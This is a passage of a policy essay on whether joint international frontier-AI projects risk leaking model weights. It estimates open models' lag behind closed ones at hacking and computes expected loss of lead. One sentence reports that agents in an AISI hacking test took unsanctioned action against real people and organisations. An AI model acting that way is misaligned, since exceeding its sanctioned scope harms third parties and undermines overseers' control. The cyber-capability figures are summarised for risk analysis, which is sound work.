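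But anyone can download GLM-5.3, so this experiment is evidence that AI can be dangerous rather than evidence that a leak would make matters worse. A leak would add only the capabilities that the best closed models have and open ones lack. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured that gap with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts on web pages. On average, the best American models ran arbitrary code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

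Leaking the weights of a leading closed model would therefore be dangerous, but leaking those of a model no better than K3 would not, because anyone can already download K3's weights. Leaked know-how is dangerous only if the recipient has enough chips and engineers to use it to train a model. Few possible partners have enough, but all the large Chinese companies do.

### How long the partner would otherwise wait

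A stolen model loses its advantage once an open-weight model matches it, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a rough measure of what someone gains from leaked weights beyond what they could get anyway.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag between open and closed models. He takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no open model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best open American model, was 177 days behind. These figures mean little without a date, because the lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then drops.

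Others use different yardsticks. Epoch AI has an index of its own, on which the average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind on this measure. Since closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, a closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as an open one of the same date:

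2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, run their own tests. In April, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model comparable to closed models six months older in general ability and four months older in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short hacking tasks, but only models nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks.

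| Measured by | Date | What the tests cover | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
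| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on ones with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Headlines can mislead in the same way. When Moonshot announced K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Within a week, CAISI and AISI had published the hacking results in which K3 fell far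 short.

Half a year is a fair estimate of how long open models take to match a newly released frontier model at hacking. A partner that trains a model jointly could gain a longer lead, because it has the model before the public does. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory finishes a model three months before releasing it, and open models catch up six months after the release, the partner is nine months ahead of anyone who waits for an open model.

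The lag could also lengthen. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The best open models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, which could stop releasing them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. But a partner with strong developers would wait less than the table suggests, since its own unpublished models may be ahead of anything it could download.

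### What a leak costs in months

A project's lead is the time during which its members have an ability and outsiders don't. A possible leak costs, on average:

expected loss of lead = chance of a leak × months by which it brings the ability forward

If the chance of a leak is 20% and a leak would bring the ability forward by 6 months, the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. If a leak would bring it forward by 24 months, the expected loss is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 months. Six months is about right for hacking ability today. Twenty-four would require an ability that no open developer could reproduce for two years, and nothing in the table comes close to that. Halving the chance of a leak saves 0.6 months in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so the same safeguard saves four times as much time when other developers are two years away from the ability rather than six months.

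The 20% is invented, and there is no record of joint frontier projects to estimate it from. The calculation also ignores how many people get the ability. If one government steals a model and keeps it secret, that adds one holder for six months, so a 20% chance of this comes to 0.2 × 6 × 1 = 1.2 holder-months. A 5% chance that someone posts the model online for a thousand groups to use comes to 0.05 × 6 × 1,000 = 300 holder-months. By this count the less likely leak is 250 times worse, although a government can do more with a model than most of those groups.

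AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Losing the first month, when most flaws are still unfixed, does more harm than losing the sixth.

Racing could add to the damage from a leak. A developer that learns a rival has its model may shorten its own tests to get ahead again, and the rival may do the same. A leak that the formula counts as 6 months of lost lead could then also eliminate testing that both would have done in that time. The formula leaves this out, and including it would require a model of how rivals respond to each other, which is much harder to build than a multiplication.

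### Whether safeguards would fail

The premise that safeguards would fail has good counterexamples. GE kept its engine core from Snecma for decades, and nobody is publicly known to have copied a centrifuge through one of Urenco's closed plants. In both cases, though, the partner could do its work without seeing the secret, which isn't possible for engineers who train a model together. The premise is therefore nearly true for joint training but much weaker for a partner that only uses or tests a model or supplies data for it.

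Rules can also go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues point out that measures that seem sufficient while nobody considers a technology sensitive may no longer be enough once its risks are clearer, as happened with nuclear research. For example, a laboratory might write access rules for a translation model and still be using them when its models can attack a network.

### An allied laboratory that publishes

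Several European governments could jointly fund a laboratory that releases the weights of every model it trains. The case for such a laboratory is strong when judged by its aims. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some technological independence. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes gathering the best researchers and giving them excellent resources to build AI that people can trust.

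Know-how would easily leave this laboratory, and its members would mostly welcome that. If the model is no better than the best open one, it adds no danger, so the argument fails at the third premise.

This would change if the laboratory succeeded. Suppose its model were four months ahead of every other open model at hacking. Publishing it would be certain to bring that ability forward by four months, a loss of 1 × 4 = 4 months. This is more than three times the expected loss of 1.2 months from a 20% chance of leaking a closed model six months ahead, and everyone would get the model. The greatest risk for a laboratory that publishes its models therefore comes from its own release decisions. It could publish its methods and weaker models, and hold back any model that beats the best open one on tests of dangerous capabilities. That would limit its openness just when it had become competitive,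 and member governments that had promised voters an open European model might find it hard to accept.

### An American laboratory whose partner hosts the weights

Suppose instead that an American company trains a closed frontier model with a foreign partner, which runs part of the training in its own data centres and keeps a full copy of the weights. All five premises can then be true of the same file. The weights are dangerous and ahead of any open model, and the partner's engineers must be able to read them. With a nine-month lead and a 20% chance of a leak, the expected loss is 1.8 months of that lead. If the partnership ends badly, the partner may keep its copy, which stays valuable until open models catch up.

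Belfield proposes an American-led project with allies and prefers the F-35 fighter to CERN as a model. The United States developed the F-35 with eight partner countries, which paid part of the cost and made many of the parts. It did not share the source code with them, even when Britain objected. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey, which lost its aircraft, had made hundreds of different parts but had never had the source code.

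An AI project along those lines would train the model at guarded American sites, with partners contributing money, chips, data and tests. Partners could run the finished model at home on protected hardware, as customers do. This would remove most of the risk to the weights but give partners very little of the independence they wanted. After the June 2026 order, many governments would question what they were getting for their money. Britain stayed in the F-35 programme without the code because it had no comparable aircraft, but a country that can download an open model six months behind the frontier can more easily refuse such terms.

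### A US–China project confined to safety tests

Belfield considers a joint US–China project to develop frontier AI neither feasible nor desirable, because of espionage and model theft. Testing is a narrower task. The two governments could agree on tests of dangerous abilities and how to run them. Each could then test its own companies' models and report the results without sending weights or training code across the border.

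The partners would share knowledge about testing, some of it sensitive, especially knowledge about how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. They could limit the risk by testing only for hacking ability, or by agreeing only on scores and procedures. China would gain little new knowledge, since its companies already test their own models. Letting Chinese testers query closed American models would be riskier, because they could save the answers and train other models on them.

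In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to check methods of enforcing a limit on the size of tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes from this that rivals can develop verification technology together while competing over what they are verifying, since all countries gain from a common standard. CAISI and AISI's evaluation of K3, published a week after Moonshot announced the model, is a more recent example of joint work, though between allies.

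The United States and China would not contribute equally to such a project. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking anyone in China, but Chinese testers can't do that with a closed American model. The United States therefore needs China's cooperation mainly to learn about models that Chinese companies don't publish. China has more to gain from access, so American officials would probably expect something in return.

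Testing can also go wrong without any theft. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If agents in a US–China test attacked a real company, each government might suspect that the other had planned it. Using dummy targets on an isolated network would reduce this danger, and the two sides would need to agree in advance on how to report an accident. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that the two governments are exploring ways to manage AI's risks even as they compete. A modest testing agreement would suit those efforts better than any form of joint training.

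### Fewer programmes, more partners

A joint project should also be compared with what its members would otherwise do. Three countries that each train their own frontier model create three sets of weights to guard. Suppose each site that holds weights has a 7% chance of losing them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is:

1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20%

That is the same as for one shared model with a copy in each country. Pooling the work at a single site would cut it to 7%. But three countries working together would probably build a stronger model than any of them could alone, and losing it would cost more. If the shared model is six months ahead of open ones and the separate models would have been two months ahead, the expected losses are:

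| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Months ahead of open models | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 20% | 2 | 0.4 months |
| One shared model, three copies | 20% | 6 | 1.2 months |
| One shared model, one site | 7% | 6 | 0.4 months |

With these numbers, pooling at one site is no riskier than working apart, and the members get a much better model. Giving every member a copy triples the loss. A real site with three nationalities on its staff would be harder to guard than a national one, so the last row probably understates the loss.

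Having fewer programmes could also reduce racing, since countries that share a model have no reason to beat each other to it. This depends on members closing their own programmes, and Belfield's plan would eventually fold the remaining projects into the joint one. A project that absorbed American companies would reduce racing because those companies do race each other. The benefit is much weaker for Europe, where no country was about to reach the frontier alone, so a successful EFAI would add a frontier programme without removing one. Nor have EUROPA, OpenEuroLLM or Mistral, which are already under way in Europe, announced that they will stop.

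Members may keep national programmes partly because joint ones are slow. In the fusion project ITER, rivals including the United States, Russia and China share the costs. It is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues write that private companies are on track to overtake it. A joint AI laboratory that ran as late would have little technology worth stealing.

Shared oversight is the better argument for partnership. A company can decide alone that its model is safe enough, but in a joint project a partner government can ask for the test results and refuse to go on. However, an inspector who sees enough to judge whether a model is dangerous will also learn something about how its developers made it, and each new partner with the right to inspect brings more staff, contractors and computers that someone has to trust. The partners could give that right to a small team that works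 at one site, answers to all of them and takes no material away. The team would know less than the engineers it was checking, but more than any outside government now knows about the models that American companies train.
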